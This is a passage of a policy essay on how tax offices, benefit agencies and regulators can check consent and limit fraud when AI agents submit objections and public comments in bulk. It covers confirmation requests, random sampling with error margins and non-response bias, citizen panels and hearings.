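When an office asks a resident to confirm an objection, it has to send the request somewhere the agent cannot answer it. The office should also treat the objection as filed on the day it arrived, even if the confirmation comes later. Otherwise a resident who was in hospital for a week could miss the legal deadline because they confirmed late.

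Limiting objections per home is safer than limiting them per account, because a fraudster can invent people but the number of homes on the tax register is fixed. The limit also lets a claims firm object for thousands of clients, as long as each home has only one open case.

If 10,000 residents object and each spends three minutes on the confirmation, the public spends 500 hours in total. If 5% do not respond and staff spend ten minutes chasing each of them, the office spends another 83 hours. That much effort is reasonable for confirming a legal challenge but would be excessive for looking up a valuation. Residents who receive too many requests would also learn to approve them without reading, which is why Loosemore's restriction to unusual or irreversible steps matters.

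It also helps if people know when they are taking an official step. *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*, from Britain's Government Digital Service, shows two separate chat screens. One is for private planning and keeps the conversation on the user's phone. The other is marked GOV.UK and warns that the government will receive what the user writes. A resident could let an agent draft ten versions of an objection on the first screen without filing any of them. This is a design idea, and an agent that goes straight to the office's website would bypass it.

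In American courts, a party seeking sanctions under Rule 11 over a bad filing must usually first give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct it, according to Florida Justice. The signer can therefore fix an honest mistake without a penalty, but the opponent has already spent time on it and waits three weeks for a remedy.

Benefits need a different balance between stopping fraud and paying quickly. A ten-day hold on a changed bank account may stop a thief, but the same hold on a first payment could leave a family without food. An office could pay new claimants promptly in small amounts and apply the hold only when someone changes the bank details. That would limit the loss from each false claim but not how many are made, so the office would still need identity checks, which also keep out some honest people.

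Institutions also cannot always undo a step. The tax office can reopen an objection, but it cannot recover a refund that a thief has already spent, and a planning authority cannot easily withdraw a permit once the builder has poured the foundations. A board that has voted on a proposed rule can do little to undo the effect of the comments it received.

### Asking a sample of the people named

When thousands of comments arrive, an agency can pick some at random and ask the people named whether they agreed to send them. Because this checks consent, the answer is equally useful whether a person, a template or an agent produced the text. The Southern California air district tried this but received five replies, too few for a useful estimate of how many people had agreed.

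More replies narrow the range. If 60 of 400 people deny their comments, the estimate is 15%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400), or about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the true share probably lies between 11.5% and 18.5%. The total number of comments hardly affects the margin, so 400 replies are about as informative for 2 million comments as for 20,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many replies.

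A random sample is also a good way to detect a problem. If only 1% of the comments lacked consent and everyone in a sample of 400 answered truthfully, the chance of finding at least one such comment would be about 98%.

The calculation assumes that the people who reply resemble those who don't. Suppose an agency writes to 2,000 people and gets 340 confirmations and 60 denials. Even these 400 replies can mislead if the 1,600 people who didn't reply differ from those who did.

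| | Victims are keen to reply | Victims are hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Names used without consent | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) |
| Replies from these people | 60 (60%) | 60 (10%) |
| Replies from people who had agreed | 340 of 1,900 (18%) | 340 of 1,400 (24%) |
| Share of replies that are denials | 15% | 15% |

In the left-hand column, people who discover a forged letter are angry and write back, while most genuine supporters ignore the question. In the right-hand column, many of the forged comments carry old or invented addresses, so the question never arrives. The agency sees 15% in both cases, and the true figure falls outside the 3.5-point margin each time.

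An agency that asks people whether they submitted the comments filed in their names would do better to contact fewer people and follow up more persistently, by post and telephone as well as email. It should take their contact details from an independent record where it can, because a campaign that supplied the addresses might also answer the questions. Suppose the agency contacts 200 people, 180 reply and 27 deny their comments. The estimate is 15%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. That margin is wider than it would be with more replies, but the 20 people who didn't reply can change the result only so much. The share of all 200 who would deny their comments must be between 13.5% and 23.5%. If the agency instead contacted 2,000 people and only 400 replied, with the same 15% denying their comments, the range would be 3% to 83%.

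At half an hour per person, the smaller check would take 100 hours of staff time. That is reasonable for a rule that affects millions of people, but perhaps not for a parish plan with 60 comments, where staff could contact everyone instead. The agency also needs to start early enough to have the results before the decision, because later results are useful mainly to investigators.

A sample lets the agency estimate the share of comments that are forged, but it can't identify the forgeries among the comments it didn't check. If 15% of the people asked deny that the comments are theirs, the agency does not know which of the remaining comments to discard. It can publish the result, tell its board not to rely on the total, and ask the organiser for records of consent. Sampling suits petitions that need a minimum number of names, because it can show whether the valid names comfortably exceed the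 threshold. If the result is close, the office has to check every name.

Sampling is much weaker protection against individual fraud. An office that audits one benefit claim in 50 will miss most false claims, though the audits can show how common those claims are and where its other checks need work.

### Decisions that depend less on volume

An agency that bases its decisions on reasons can ignore how many times it receives the same one. For a proposed rule on gas heaters, staff could list each distinct argument with the evidence for it and the agency's answer, but leave out how many times they received it. If one person complained about installation costs and ten thousand AI agents repeated the complaint, the repetitions would then add no weight to it.

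But agents can also produce many different arguments, and somebody has to read them. At three minutes each, 20,000 comments take 1,000 hours to read. Software can group the comments by subject, and staff can check a sample of each group for points the software missed. A page limit would also help, provided that people can attach technical evidence separately.

Reasons also rest on factual claims, which can be false, like the invented social worker's story in Weiss's Medicaid experiment. If a decision would depend on somebody's personal experience, the agency should contact that person or find other evidence for the claim. It can leave other stories unchecked to keep the burden small.

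How many people a rule would hurt, and how strongly they feel, can be relevant, so an institution that ignores the number of comments can miss useful information. But comments are a poor way to find out, even when all of them are genuine, because the people who write in are not typical of the public.

A randomly selected panel is better for this. The agency draws names from a register of residents, invites them by post and chooses among the volunteers so that the panel resembles the area in age, income and neighbourhood. A campaign cannot gain extra seats by sending 20,000 emails. The members hear from experts and opponents, discuss the proposal and report their conclusions. DemocracyNext has suggested citizen assemblies of this kind for decisions about what gets built, according to *#19 The pause before action*, a design newsletter from Projects by IF.

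Panels have the same non-response problem as samples. If only one invited household in 20 volunteers, the volunteers may be more political or have more free time than their neighbours, and matching them by age and income won't correct for that. A panel is also too small to serve as an opinion poll. With 60 members and an evenly divided public, chance could move the result by about 13 points either way, compared with about 3 points for a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people. If each survey invitation carries a single-use code, a resident's agent can answer for that resident but not for anyone else. A panel is still useful for learning what reasons people give after they have had time to consider the question.

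Both methods take weeks or months and cost far more than opening an email inbox, so they suit a regional air-quality rule better than a change to parking hours. They also cannot replace a public comment period where the law requires one, because a person with specific knowledge, such as an engineer who knows that a valve will fail, is unlikely to be on the panel. They are no use for a tax objection, because the resident has a right to a decision on their own home however many other people object.

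At an in-person hearing, officials can see who is speaking and ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a comment or a survey. The speaker may still read out text that AI wrote, but has to explain and defend it if a board member asks what it means. A video hearing gives weaker assurance, because an avatar can appear on screen and not every official will notice it as quickly as Justice Manzanet-Daniels did.

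Hearings are not representative, however, because they favour people who can travel, take time off work and speak confidently in public, and because an organised campaign can fill a room with supporters. An agency could reserve some speaking places for residents chosen by lot and pay for their travel and childcare. It should still accept written evidence from people who cannot come, including those who need an agent's help to write it.
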